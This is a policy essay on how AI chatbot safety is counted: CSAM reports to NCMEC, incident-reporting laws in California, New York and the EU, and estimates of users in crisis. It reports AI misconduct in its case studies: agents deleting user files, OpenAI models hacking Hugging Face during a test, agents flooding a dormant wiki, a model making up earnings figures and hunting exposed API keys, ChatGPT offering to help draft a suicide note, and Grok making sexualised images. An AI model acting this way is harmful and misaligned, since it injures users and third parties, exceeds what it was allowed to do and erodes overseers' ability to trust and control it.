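| What the report was about | Reports in 2025 |
|---|---|
| Using AI to alter or engage with a CSAM file, without a text prompt | over 145,000 |
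| Trying to generate CSAM by uploading a file and writing prompts | over 30,000 |
| CSAM that a company found in training data | over 12,000 |
| Generating or possessing AI-made CSAM | over 7,000 |
| Other uses, such as exploitation through chat | over 3,000 |
| Not enough information to tell | over 200,000 |

Only about 2% of the reports are known to concern users who generated or possessed AI-made CSAM, although the true share could be much higher because half of all reports are unclear. NCMEC's annual report gives a higher figure of 182,000 reports of offenders "possessing, generating or attempting to generate" such material. That number equals the sum of the 7,000, the 30,000 and the 145,000, so about 80% of it seems to come from the vague category of altering or engaging with a file.

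The number of known victims is far smaller than any of these counts. NCMEC identified more than 275 direct victims of AI-made CSAM in 2024 and 2025. The real number is surely higher, because police never identify many of the children in abuse images, but the 400,000 reports clearly don't each represent a different child.

### Whether investigators can use the reports

NCMEC needs to know where an offence happened so that it can send the report to the right police force. It published a list of companies that sent at least 100 reports in 2025 and did not include adequate location information in more than half of them. The list includes Amazon AI Services, Character Technologies (which ran Character.AI's companion chatbots), xAI and the image-generation company Invoke AI. None of Invoke AI's 2,838 reports had usable location information, according to TechNadu's *8 Tech Giants’ CSAM Reporting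 Deficiencies Investigated Following NCMEC Documented Findings*.

OpenAI and Anthropic aren't on the list, which is mildly reassuring, but a company could be left off even if 49% of its reports lacked a location.

Public criticism seems to have helped. Grassley questioned eight companies in April 2026, including Amazon and xAI. By August, NCMEC had told him that all eight had taken "substantive measures" to improve, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley's Big Tech Investigation Yields Child Safety Results*.

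Companies are still bad at flagging which images are AI-generated. From 2023 to 2025, NCMEC's staff labelled more than 158,000 reported images and videos as AI-made, while the companies had flagged just over 11,000. Without that label, detectives may spend weeks looking for a child who doesn't exist. Labelling a real image as AI-made could be worse, because detectives might stop looking for the child in it.

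## What counts as a safety incident

A safety incident is an event in which a chatbot or its use caused serious harm or nearly did. It can begin with the model as well as with a user, while bans, police referrals and CyberTipline reports mostly begin with something a user did. The half-yearly pages of OpenAI and Anthropic don't include a count of safety incidents, and the laws that require companies to report them differ on which events count.

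It helps to separate harm from near misses and hazards. If an AI agent (a model that carries out tasks on a computer) tends to delete files that get in its way, that tendency is a hazard even before it causes trouble. If the agent tries to delete a customer's database, the result is a near miss when a permission setting stops it and harm when the customer loses the database.

The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly rich countries, runs a monitor of AI news that uses two labels, "incident" for actual harm and "hazard" for something that could plausibly lead to it. The OECD labels its entry *OpenAI GPT-5.6 AI Model Deletes User Files and Databases, Causing Data Loss* (2026) an incident because users lost data. It labels *OpenAI Warns of High Cybersecurity Risks from Next-Gen AI Models* (2025) a hazard because nobody had yet suffered any harm. A total that mixed the two would be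 hard to interpret because a deletion that a safeguard blocked, which is partly good news, would count the same as a lost database.

### Misuse, harmful answers, agents and breaches

Misuse is when a user wants to do harm and the chatbot helps, for example by writing scam messages for a fraudster. A harmful answer can go to a user who means no harm, such as someone asking for medical advice. An unauthorised action is something an agent does that nobody asked for, like the deletions by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A data breach exposes information to someone with no right to it, and may have nothing to do with how the model behaves, as when a thief copies a database of conversations.

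Companies often handle these events under different procedures. OpenAI's policy for security flaws that could compromise its systems, software or data excludes jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safeguards) and false answers, which the company asks people to report elsewhere. Legal duties differ too. Data-breach laws often require a company to tell the people whose data leaked, while the AI incident laws described below only require it to tell an authority.

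One event can belong to two categories. When OpenAI's models hacked the startup Hugging Face in July 2026, the event was a problem with AI agents for OpenAI and a security breach for Hugging Face.

### "Critical safety incident" in California and New York

SB 53, the Californian law that uses "transparency report" for a document about a model, has been in force since January 2026. Under the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), a "critical safety incident" is any of the following:

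- someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights (the numbers that determine how it responds), changes them or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury,
- harm results when a "catastrophic risk" becomes reality,
- loss of control of a frontier model causes death or bodily injury,
- a frontier model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, and in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

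A risk counts as catastrophic only if a frontier model could contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The harm must also come from the model giving expert help with weapons of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control. If a chatbot contributed to 60 separate suicides, each would count as its own incident with one death, far below the threshold.

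Only the deception clause can cover an event that has harmed nobody. The law therefore does not cover most near misses, or hazards such as a known tendency to delete files.

A developer has 15 days from discovering a critical safety incident to report it to California's Office of Emergency Services. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell a suitable authority, such as the police. The duty applies to anyone who trains a model with more than 10^26 computing operations, but the law's fine of up to $1 million applies only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

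New York's governor signed the final version of the state's RAISE Act on 27 March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The amendment brought the Act much closer to SB 53. Both laws list the same four kinds of critical safety incident and, as Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* explains, define catastrophic risk the same way. The main difference is that New York will give developers 72 hours to report an incident, while SB 53 gives them 15 days. Developers will report to the state's Department of Financial Services, where a new office will administer the Act, according to the law firm Davis Polk.

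Both states require a report to include only the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, "a short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether it involved the company's internal use of a model. That is enough to alert an official, but a developer could comply without explaining the cause.

### "Serious incident" in the European Union

The EU AI Act sets a much lower threshold for a serious incident, defining it as one that directly or indirectly leads to the death of even one person, serious harm to a person's health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment.

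The Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents "without undue delay". The EU's code of practice, which companies sign voluntarily to show that they comply, sets deadlines, counted from when the provider becomes aware of the incident: two days for disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for other serious incidents. OpenAI has signed the whole code, whose safety chapter has applied since August 2025, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks*.

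European reports must also contain much more, including the chain of events, the model's involvement, the harm, the corrective actions and an analysis of the root cause, according to the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety. Companies must send updates every four weeks until they resolve the incident, then a final report within 60 days. They must also look for incidents in news stories, research papers and incident databases.

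| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | EU (AI Act and code) |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force from | January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | August 2025 |
| Death or injury of one person | Only after loss of control or interference with weights | Same as California | Any death or serious harm to health |
| Property damage alone | Above $1 billion in one incident | Same as California | "Serious" harm |
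| Violation of rights | No | No | Yes, if it breaches EU obligations |
| Cyberattack without injury | Only if catastrophic | Same as California | Yes, if serious |
| Deception of the developer, without harm | Yes, if it shows increased catastrophic risk | Same as California | No separate category |
| Deadline | 15 days, or 24 hours if danger is imminent | 72 hours, or 24 hours if danger is imminent | 2 to 15 days |
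| Recipient | Office of Emergency Services | Department of Financial Services | AI Office and national authorities |

### What the public gets

All these reports go to authorities. SB 53 exempts them from California's public-records law, so journalists can't obtain them through a records request. The California news outlet CalMatters (2025) counted this among the law's limitations, writing that its transparency measures "stop short of full public visibility."

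The public should instead get a yearly summary. The Office of Emergency Services must send the legislature and the governor "anonymized and aggregated information" about the incidents it has reviewed. The State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code* gives 1 January 2027 as the first due date and has a space for a link to each year's report. The Office must leave out anything that would compromise trade secrets, a developer's cybersecurity, public safety or national security. New York's new office will also publish annual reports.

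If a California summary lists no incidents, there may have been no serious events, developers may have failed to notice or report them, or the events may not have met the definition. Three real events suggest how often the definition would be the reason.

### A death after conversations with ChatGPT

Adam Raine, who was 16, killed himself in April 2025 after repeatedly telling ChatGPT about his suicidal thoughts. According to *Do Chatbot Developers Act Responsibly toward their Users?* (2026), the chatbot offered to help him draft a suicide note. His family discovered the conversations after his death and sued OpenAI, and the public learned about the case from that lawsuit rather than from anything OpenAI was required to publish. Seven other plaintiffs sued the company in the following months.

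He died before any of these laws applied. If the same thing happened in California today, SB 53 would probably not require a report. A single death isn't a catastrophe under the law, so only the clause about loss of control might fit, and the law doesn't define that phrase. A lawyer could argue that a model which ignores its training is out of control, but a chatbot that gives a terrible answer in an ordinary conversation hasn't escaped human control. New York's Act would have the same problem.

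In the EU, OpenAI would probably have to report such a death within ten days. It could dispute that ChatGPT caused the death, though the words "directly or indirectly" make that harder.

OpenAI's half-yearly page has no category for such a death. The company estimates how many users show signs of suicidal thinking, but those estimates don't cover what happened to the users afterwards.

### Sexualised images from Grok

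In January 2026, users of X asked Grok, xAI's chatbot, to alter photographs of real people, and it produced sexualised images of women and, in some cases, children. This was misuse, since the users wanted the images, but it was also a failure of the model, which should have refused.

SB 53 would not require a report, because the images caused no bodily injury, fell far below the catastrophic threshold and didn't involve deceiving xAI. The amended RAISE Act wouldn't require one either.

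The EU definition fits better. The images could count as a breach of obligations that protect fundamental rights, or as serious harm to a victim's health, and either would give the company 15 days to report. But the deadline may not achieve much, because a company can easily decide that it hasn't breached any obligation, and regulators may need years to prove otherwise.

Existing periodic reports could capture parts of the episode. Images that met the US definition of CSAM belonged in reports to the CyberTipline, but sexualised images of adults didn't. X also files moderation reports under the DSA, but the templates are designed for users' material. Grok's own account posted many of the images in reply to users, so it isn't obvious where X should count them. Even a full count of deleted posts wouldn't show how many people Grok had digitally undressed.

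### The disclosure of the Hugging Face hack

The attack on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, took place on 11 July 2026. According to KQED, Hugging Face announced the breach on 16 July and wrote that it matched the "agentic attacker" scenario the industry had been predicting. On 21 July, OpenAI announced that its own models had carried out the attack during a test of their hacking abilities. Covino, Mittelsteadt and O'Brien, in *The OpenAI/Hugging Face Incident*, call it the first publicly disclosed and verified case of AI models breaking into an uninvolved party's systems entirely on their own.

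The public heard about the attack from the victim after five days and learned who was responsible after ten. OpenAI called its findings "preliminary" and said it was sharing them early to help defenders, according to Common Dreams.

At a state hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow of the Office of Emergency Services said the hack "did not meet the threshold" for a report under California's SB 53, according to Mission Local. But the Institute for Law & AI, a legal think tank, considers it "far from clear" whether the hack triggered SB 53 or the similar laws in New York and Illinois.

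I think Snow's reading is defensible. The event caused no deaths or injuries, and there is no sign of $1 billion in damage, so only the deception clause could apply. That would require showing that the models deceived OpenAI, rather than just got past its controls. But a law about catastrophic AI risk looks badly drafted if it doesn't cover this event. OpenAI seems to agree that the law needs work. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* describes OpenAI's campaign for amendments, and OpenAI called in its newsletter for a duty to monitor frontier models for potential serious incidents during training and evaluation.

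The hack looks like a serious cybersecurity breach under the EU code, so OpenAI would have had to report it within five days of learning of it. The code doesn't require OpenAI or the AI Office to tell the public whether OpenAI made a report.

No half-yearly table had a row for the hack, and there was no outside user to ban.

### What companies publish on incidents

The most established publications are threat-intelligence reports, which are case studies of misuse. The Future of Life Institute lists eight from OpenAI between February 2024 and October 2025, and two from Anthropic in 2025. In its reports, OpenAI names groups such as Storm-2035, describes tactics such as phishing and influence campaigns, and sometimes gives the number of accounts banned. In January 2025, Google published a similar study of how attackers used Gemini. Meta reported on influence operations on its social networks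 but not on misuse of its frontier models. The Institute found no threat-intelligence reports from xAI.

These reports help people who defend against fraud and propaganda, but they cover only misuse. Raine's death and the Hugging Face hack would not normally appear in one, because neither involved a malicious user to expose.

OpenAI began to fill part of this gap in September 2026, after an incident involving its agents became public. On 4 September, researchers published a report about roughly 17,000 posts that the agents had written on DSEwiki, a long-dormant German wiki for software developers. The next day the company acknowledged that it had not publicly disclosed the episode, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). Reuters reported that OpenAI's leaders had known about the posts for weeks. The Next Web points out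 that the episode doesn't fit cleanly into the EU code's categories either, since filling an abandoned wiki with posts is neither a security breach nor an obvious serious harm.

OpenAI then published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* on 16 September, together with reports on six other cases. According to Fried and Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*, any employee can flag a suspected case, which the safety and alignment teams then review. OpenAI aims to publish cases that are ready for disclosure within six business days, and those that need a minor investigation within 12. Complex cases, typically ones that involve other companies, take longer. Employees who think a case should be public can appeal to senior leaders if their colleagues overrule them.

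The six cases are mostly near misses or hazards that would be hard to fit into any of the legal definitions. In one, a model searched public code repositories for exposed API keys (passwords that let software use a service), and made up company earnings figures when it couldn't get the real data. OpenAI says it observed all six in the last six months, but Fried and Sabin date the earliest to October 2025, eleven months before publication. Perhaps the company took months to notice it, and a deadline of six business days doesn't help while behaviour goes unnoticed.

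The framework is voluntary, and some safety researchers doubt that this is enough, according to Fortune (2026). OpenAI decides which cases qualify, and readers can't tell from the six published cases how many its staff flagged. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* describes a broader internal process, an incident response plan under which staff assess possible incidents, rate their severity and then decide whether the law requires a report. The plan covers more kinds of event than the laws do, so its records would presumably include many incidents that OpenAI never reports to an authority.

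OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November) has a separate section on "Incident Response and Disclosure", alongside others on how the company contains, tests and monitors models from training to release. Disclosure is now part of OpenAI's stated safety practice, but this falls well short of a regular count of incidents.

### Records based on the press

Outsiders also keep records of incidents, and the best known is the AI Incident Database, a public collection of news reports about harms and near harms that people attribute to AI systems. Anyone can submit a report, and editors group reports about the same event, so 50 articles about one lawsuit count as one incident. The database covers incidents at companies that publish nothing themselves, as well as harms far too small to count under SB 53. It is useful for checking whether something has happened before.

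An incident database built from news reports is a poor guide to how often something happens. Journalists write about famous companies, dramatic deaths and events that leave documents, such as lawsuits. A fake nude that humiliates a schoolgirl in a small town may never reach a newspaper, particularly one in a language the database's editors read. One German wiki held thousands of posts by AI agents before anyone wrote about them. The number of recorded incidents can also rise just because more journalists cover AI.

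Automated monitoring adds another kind of error. The OECD's monitor, which uses AI to summarise the news, includes an entry titled *OpenAI Disbands AI Risk Oversight Team Amid Safety Concerns and Past Incident* (2026), on the grounds that closing the team "plausibly increases the chance of future AI incidents". That may be true, but a reorganisation is very different from a deleted database, and a reader who counts entries about OpenAI will count both.

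### Lawsuits, attackers and the example of aviation

Companies have an understandable reason to publish less about incidents, since their lawyers could easily conclude that disclosure increases legal risk. Duball's *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices* reports that California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened an investigation into OpenAI in September 2026 and had served it with a subpoena by early October. He sued in November, saying that OpenAI's lack of safeguards led to the Hugging Face hack, according to LAist's *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack* (2026).

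Silence would also have been risky, because Hugging Face had already announced the breach and someone might have traced it to OpenAI. The wiki episode shows how bad a company looks when outsiders discover an incident first. But the lawyer's advice makes sense for incidents that outsiders would never discover, and the public can learn about those only if the company discloses them.

Aviation has dealt with this problem for decades. Since 1976, American pilots and air traffic controllers have been able to report mistakes confidentially to NASA, which doesn't regulate them. NASA removes identifying details and publishes many of the reports. The regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration, generally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the person reported it within ten days. These protections don't cover accidents or crimes. The National Transportation Safety Board investigates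 accidents, usually publishing a short preliminary report within weeks and its conclusions a year or more later. US law keeps those conclusions out of lawsuits for damages, so victims who sue must prove their case with other evidence.

Delaying the publication of technical details would work well for AI. A company could announce an incident promptly and withhold the details until it had fixed the weakness, as software companies often do with security flaws. OpenAI's framework already allows an initial notice before an investigation is complete, and allows delays for security reasons. Withholding details would also address most of the concern about teaching attackers, who would learn much more from a working jailbreak than from a summary of the damage. Companies that publish threat-intelligence reports evidently think they can describe attackers' methods without helping future attackers too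 much.

Anonymity would work less well for AI developers than for pilots, because there are hundreds of thousands of pilots but only a few frontier developers. Readers could probably guess whose model had escaped from a test. If California's summary is vague enough to prevent that, it may be too vague for other developers to learn from.

Aviation's distinction between mistakes and accidents is probably the most useful idea to borrow. Legal protection for reports of near misses would encourage companies to disclose events they could otherwise hide, and would do the public little harm, since nobody was hurt. The same protection would be much harder to defend after a death like Adam Raine's, when a lawsuit may be a family's only way to find out what happened.

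## Counting users in crisis

Many people tell chatbots that they are thinking of suicide, and the counts described so far miss nearly all of them. Companies don't normally ban someone for being suicidal, and they usually find nothing in the conversation that they would report to NCMEC. Incident laws apply, if at all, only when someone dies or is seriously harmed. OpenAI refers cases to the police only when they involve harm to others.

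Some users in crisis may technically have broken a rule. After Adam Raine's family sued, OpenAI replied that he had violated its terms, which prohibit using ChatGPT for "suicide" or "self-harm", according to PolitiFact. But banning everyone who mentioned suicide would cut people off when they were asking for help, so bans would be a poor way to count users in crisis.

A company can estimate prevalence, meaning the share of users who show signs of a crisis. It can also count crisis referrals, which are chat messages that direct a user who may be at risk to a suicide hotline or similar service. OpenAI has published prevalence estimates, and California will soon require some companies to count referrals.

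### OpenAI's estimates of October 2025

*What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) reports that for much of 2025 OpenAI's investigators searched for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation, but not for self-harm or psychological distress. The company has since begun to search for discussions of suicide, and on 27 October it published the estimates below in *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025). The third column applies them to the 800 million people who used ChatGPT each week at the time.

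| Possible sign of | Share of weekly users | People per week | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 0.05% |
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 | 0.01% |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 0.03% |

The rows overlap because some users show more than one sign. The total could be as low as 1.2 million people a week, if everyone in the smaller groups also belongs to a larger one, or as high as almost 3 million.

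The number of people over a year is even less certain. It could range from 1.2 million, if the same users showed signs of suicidal planning every week, to about 62 million, if different users did each week.

The two figures in the first row also use different definitions. The share of users covers only explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, while the share of messages includes implicit signs and suicidal thoughts in general, so dividing one by the other won't show how many such messages a suicidal user sends.

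Dawn reported the figure in the first row under the headline *Over a million people every week show ‘suicidal intent’ on ChatGPT*. OpenAI's own phrase is more cautious: "explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent". The estimate measures what people tell ChatGPT rather than how many of its users are suicidal. Some of the people it counts may have been writing fiction or worrying about a friend, and it misses anyone who is suicidal but doesn't mention it to ChatGPT.

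### How far to trust the estimates

Hill and Valentino-DeVries write that OpenAI's safety team analysed "a statistical sample" of conversations. OpenAI describes taxonomies, which are detailed guides to the signs of each problem, and it had outside clinicians review its definitions. It also mentions conversations "flagged by our system", so software probably did at least some of the sorting. OpenAI doesn't give the size of the sample, explain how it drew it, or publish the error rate of the people or software that graded the conversations.

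The post reports that clinicians agreed with each other 71% to 77% of the time, but they were judging whether ChatGPT's answers were good, not whether users were in crisis. Even for judging answers, that agreement is modest, since two people deciding by coin toss would agree half the time.

Detection errors can greatly distort estimates of something rare. Suppose a company samples 100,000 users, of whom 150 show signs of suicidal planning. Its software catches 120 of them and wrongly flags 0.1% of everyone else, or about 100 people. That makes about 220 flagged users, so prevalence appears to be 0.22% instead of 0.15%.

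The company can correct this if it knows how often the software errs. It subtracts the 100 false flags, then divides the remaining 120 by 0.8, because the software catches 80% of real cases, and gets the true count of 150. But if it believes the software wrongly flags only 0.05% of users, it will subtract 50 and arrive at about 212, which is over 40% too high. OpenAI warns that small differences in measurement can significantly affect its numbers.

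Chance adds further error, which is larger in smaller samples. A random sample of 100,000 users would usually contain between 126 and 174 real cases, giving a prevalence of 0.13% to 0.17%. With 10,000 users, the range would be roughly 8 to 22 cases, or 0.08% to 0.22%, and a company could easily mistake random variation between samples for a trend.

Some mental-health professionals told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that OpenAI may be understating the risk, since studies suggest that 5% to 15% of people could be prone to delusional thinking. That range is compatible with the 0.07% estimate, which covers only users who show signs of psychosis or mania to a chatbot in a particular week. But it suggests that a flattering chatbot could harm far more people than are in crisis at any one time.

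### How often ChatGPT answers badly

How much the prevalence of distress matters depends partly on how well ChatGPT responds. OpenAI estimates that an update to GPT-5 cut the rate of answers that fall short of the company's standards by 65% in conversations about suicide and self-harm, but it doesn't give the rate itself. The rate could have fallen from 10% to 3.5% or from 1% to 0.35%, and with so many suicidal users, the difference in the number of inadequate answers would be large.

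OpenAI's tests are good evidence that its updated model handles conversations about self-harm and suicide better than earlier models. On more than 1,000 difficult conversations, an automated grader found that the model behaved as OpenAI wanted in 91% of cases, up from 77% for the previous version. Clinicians who compared it with the older GPT-4o found 52% fewer undesired answers. But OpenAI chose the test cases because models were likely to fail them, so the remaining 9% isn't the failure rate in ordinary use.

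In May 2026, OpenAI reported further progress in *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations*. ChatGPT can now draw on "safety summaries", short temporary notes about warning signs in a user's earlier conversations. Safe responses improved by 50% in tests of long conversations about suicide and self-harm. The post has no new estimate of how many users are in crisis, so it doesn't show whether the shares from October 2025 have changed.

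### Steven Adler's call for regular figures

Steven Adler, who used to lead product safety at OpenAI, had asked for that comparison. In a New York Times essay, an edited version of which appears in DT Next's *Moral hazard*, he argued that OpenAI should report on mental-health risks regularly, perhaps every quarter, as YouTube, Meta and Reddit do for other safety problems. He called the October figures a small step and wrote, in a line quoted by Deepfake Watch, that OpenAI published them "without comparison to rates from the past few months". The omission was particularly unfortunate because Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had just announced that the company had mitigated the serious mental-health problems and would allow erotic conversations for adults. A figure from before the update could have supported or undermined his claim about mitigation.

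Georgetown Law (2025) similarly criticizes OpenAI for neither describing its method in detail nor committing to update the figures. It also questions how independent the clinicians are.

OpenAI warns in its post that its tools will change and that "future measurements may not be directly comparable to past ones." This is a good reason for caution, but a weak reason to publish only once, because OpenAI could apply both the old and new methods to the same sample whenever it changes its method, and publish both results.

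A better argument for being reluctant to publish these figures is that they attract bad headlines. OpenAI's estimate led to stories about a million suicidal users, while a competitor that measured nothing would have had no figure for journalists to report. Companies are more likely to publish such figures if all of them have to.

### California's SB 243

California has imposed a duty of this kind, though for a different number. Under the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025), the operator of a "companion chatbot" may let it talk to users only if it has a protocol for preventing the chatbot from producing content about suicide or self-harm. The protocol must include a crisis referral when a user expresses suicidal thoughts. From 1 July 2027, operators must report three things every year to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention:

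- how many crisis referrals they issued in the previous calendar year,
- their protocols for detecting, removing and responding to suicidal thoughts expressed by users,
- their protocols for stopping the chatbot from responding about suicidal thoughts or actions.

The Office must post data from the reports on its website, but the law sets no deadline for this. The first reports should cover 2026.

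It is unclear which chatbots the law covers. An analysis for the California Legislature contrasts general-use models such as ChatGPT and Gemini with products like Replika and Character.AI, whose makers market them as companions. But the law's definition depends on what a chatbot can do. It covers any system that gives human-like responses and can meet a user's social needs, including by sustaining a relationship over time, with exceptions such as bots used only for customer service. ChatGPT seems to fit this definition, and OpenAI's estimate that 0.15% of weekly users may be unusually attached to it would make that harder to dispute.

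According to another analysis for the California Legislature, an earlier draft required operators to report how often they detected suicidal thoughts among users and how often the chatbot itself brought up suicide. The draft also required regular audits by an independent third party. The final law has none of these requirements. The most regrettable loss is the count of how often the chatbot brought up suicide, because it was the only measure of harmful behaviour by the chatbot.

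The clause that requires operators to use "evidence-based methods for measuring suicidal ideation" may be left over from the old design. Operators no longer have to report the results.

The law also doesn't define precisely what counts as one referral. If ChatGPT shows a hotline number five times in one conversation, "the number of times" suggests five referrals, but another company might record one. The law doesn't limit the count to users in California either. If ChatGPT issued one referral a week to each of the 1.2 million users in OpenAI's estimate, its worldwide total would be about 62 million a year, while a competitor that counted only Californians might report a few thousand.

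Enforcement of the reporting duty looks weak. SB 243 itself sets no fine for failing to file a report. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for the greater of their losses or $1,000 per violation, but a user would struggle to prove that a missing report injured them.

### What a count of referrals leaves out

Under SB 243, the annual report may include "only" the listed items. These leave out the company's number of users, which would turn the count of referrals into a rate. They also leave out users' ages, though a thousand referrals to 14-year-olds would worry most people more than a thousand to adults. A company that wants to publish either figure must do so somewhere else.

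The count also doesn't record what happened after a referral, including whether the person called the hotline or ignored it. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, ChatGPT periodically suggested a crisis hotline to Adam Raine while also discouraging him from telling his family about his intentions. Under SB 243, each suggestion might have counted as a referral, and the total would not have distinguished his conversations from ones in which the chatbot helped.

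OpenAI's first report on teenagers' use of ChatGPT, from October 2026, measured what users did after seeing a reminder to take a break. In nearly half of the teenagers' conversations in which a reminder appeared, the user took a break or ended the chat within five minutes, according to Geo News' *OpenAI says teens use ChatGPT for under 15 minutes a day* (2026). A company could similarly publish the share of users who tapped on a hotline number. Such figures need a comparison, though. Many chats would have ended within five minutes anyway, so OpenAI's result doesn't show that the reminders work.

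The most serious omission is the number of people who needed a referral and didn't get one. A company whose software misses most suicidal users will report few referrals, and may appear to have few users in crisis.

Tests by Common Sense Media, a nonprofit, suggest that missed cases are a problem. The Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* reports that the nonprofit's testers explicitly discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating on more than a dozen new teenage accounts linked to a parent's, and that the parents received no alerts. ChatGPT also did not reliably suggest a crisis hotline or professional help.

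OpenAI disputes the results. It told Reuters that linking accounts and activating alerts can take hours, so much of the testing may have ended before the alerts were working. Common Sense Media replied that some of the accounts had been linked for long enough, and that alerts came only for accounts with weeks of sensitive conversations. The delay could explain some of the missing alerts, but OpenAI's response, as Geo News reports it, doesn't address the missing hotline suggestions. About a dozen accounts are too few to estimate how often ChatGPT misses a real teenager in crisis. OpenAI could estimate this by running many more such tests on accounts with working alerts and publishing what share produced a referral or an alert and how quickly.

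### Three ways for referrals to double

Suppose a chatbot issues 8,000 crisis referrals in one year and 16,000 in the next. For simplicity, each referral goes to a different person in crisis. The last three columns give possible explanations for the second year's total.

| | First year | More users | More sensitive detector | More distress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Users | 10 million | 20 million | 10 million | 10 million |
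| Users in crisis | 20,000 | 40,000 | 20,000 | 40,000 |
| Prevalence | 0.2% | 0.2% | 0.2% | 0.4% |
| Share of users in crisis who get a referral | 40% | 40% | 80% | 40% |
| Crisis referrals | 8,000 | 16,000 | 16,000 | 16,000 |
| Users in crisis who get no referral | 12,000 | 24,000 | 4,000 | 24,000 |

SB 243 requires companies to report only the figure in the fifth row, which is the same under all three explanations. But a better detector would be good news, because the chatbot would miss two thirds fewer people. If distress had doubled, the company would urgently need to find out why, and whether its chatbot was contributing.

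Dividing referrals by the number of users shows whether growth caused the increase. If the chatbot's audience doubled, the rate would stay at 0.8 referrals per 1,000 users, but under either of the other explanations it would rise to 1.6.

The share of users flagged by the company's detector would double from 0.08% to 0.16% whether the detector had improved or distress had doubled. To tell which had happened, the company needs an estimate of prevalence that doesn't depend on the detector. It should have trained reviewers grade a random sample each year by the same rules. They would find about 20 people in crisis per 10,000 users if only the detector had changed, and about 40 if distress had doubled.

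Several causes will affect the number of referrals at once. For example, OpenAI's safety summaries may lead ChatGPT to offer a hotline because of something a user wrote last week, which would raise referrals even if nobody's mental health had changed. Showing the hotline after every worrying message, instead of once per conversation, would also raise them. If companies published the number of different people who received a referral, readers could detect increases caused by showing the hotline to the same people more often.

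Reading enough conversations takes a lot of work, but software can reduce it. Suppose it divides a million users into 5,000 whose chats look worrying and 995,000 whose chats don't. Reviewers check a random 1,000 of the worrying group and find 300 people in crisis, which implies 1,500 in the whole group. They then check 10,000 of the others and find one, which implies about 100 more. The estimated prevalence is 0.16%, after 11,000 checks instead of a million. The estimate is still imprecise, because finding one more person among the 10,000 would have added about 100 to the total.

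Sampling also intrudes on privacy, since most of the people whose chats are read would have written nothing worrying. The company could first remove names and other identifying details, or have a model do most of the reading and people check a small part of its work.

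## What outsiders can infer from the published figures

Readers can rarely tell from the published figures whether one chatbot is safer than another, or safer than it was last year. One reason is that most companies publish very little about their chatbots.

### Who publishes what

In the table, "not found" means a search turned up no figure for the chatbot, though the company may publish one. "Not separate" means the company publishes figures for its products or platforms without giving separate ones for the chatbot.

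| Company (chatbot) | Government requests | Police referrals | Bans and appeals | CSAM reports | Incidents | Users in crisis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (ChatGPT) | Half-yearly | One quarter | EU only | Half-yearly | Case studies | One estimate, 2025 |
| Anthropic (Claude) | Half-yearly | Not found | Half-yearly | Half-yearly | Case studies | Not found |
| Google (Gemini) | Not separate | Not found | Not found | Not separate | One misuse study, 2025 | Not found |
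| Meta (Meta AI) | Not separate | Not found | Not separate | Not separate | Social networks only | Not found |
| Microsoft (Copilot) | Not separate | Mentioned, no count | Not found | Not found | Not found | Not found |
| xAI (Grok) | Not found | Not found | Not found | Totals given to a senator | Not found | Not found |
| Character.AI | Not found | Not found | Not found | Not found | Not found | Not found |
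| DeepSeek | Not found | Not found | Not found | Not found | Not found | Not found |
| Alibaba (Qwen) | Not found | Not found | Not found | Not found | Not found | Not found |

OpenAI is the only company that publishes something under every heading, but it gives regular worldwide counts only for government requests and CSAM reports. Anthropic gives regular worldwide counts for both of these, and also for bans and appeals.

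Google, Meta and Microsoft published transparency reports long before they had chatbots, and they haven't really adapted the reports to cover chatbots. Google's European moderation report for the first half of 2025 covers Search, Maps, Play, Shopping and YouTube, but not the Gemini app. Meta sent more than 2.6 million reports to NCMEC in the last quarter of 2025, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Holds Big Tech's Feet to the Fire*. That is about 20 times what OpenAI sent in the following half-year, but the total doesn't show whether any of the reports involved Meta's chatbot.

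xAI publishes a "CCPA Transparency Report", named after a Californian privacy law. It counts users' requests about their own data, including 229,589 downloads in 2025, and has nothing to do with moderation or the police.

For the Chinese companies, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) describes legal requirements rather than company figures. Chinese rules require chatbot providers to remove unlawful AI-generated content and report it to the authorities. The Chinese government may therefore have counts of this content that the public never sees.

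NCMEC publishes the number of reports it receives from each company every year, which partly makes up for what the companies don't disclose themselves. For example, Character.AI's maker must have sent at least 100 reports in 2025, because NCMEC lists it among the companies that sent that many and whose reports often lacked a location.

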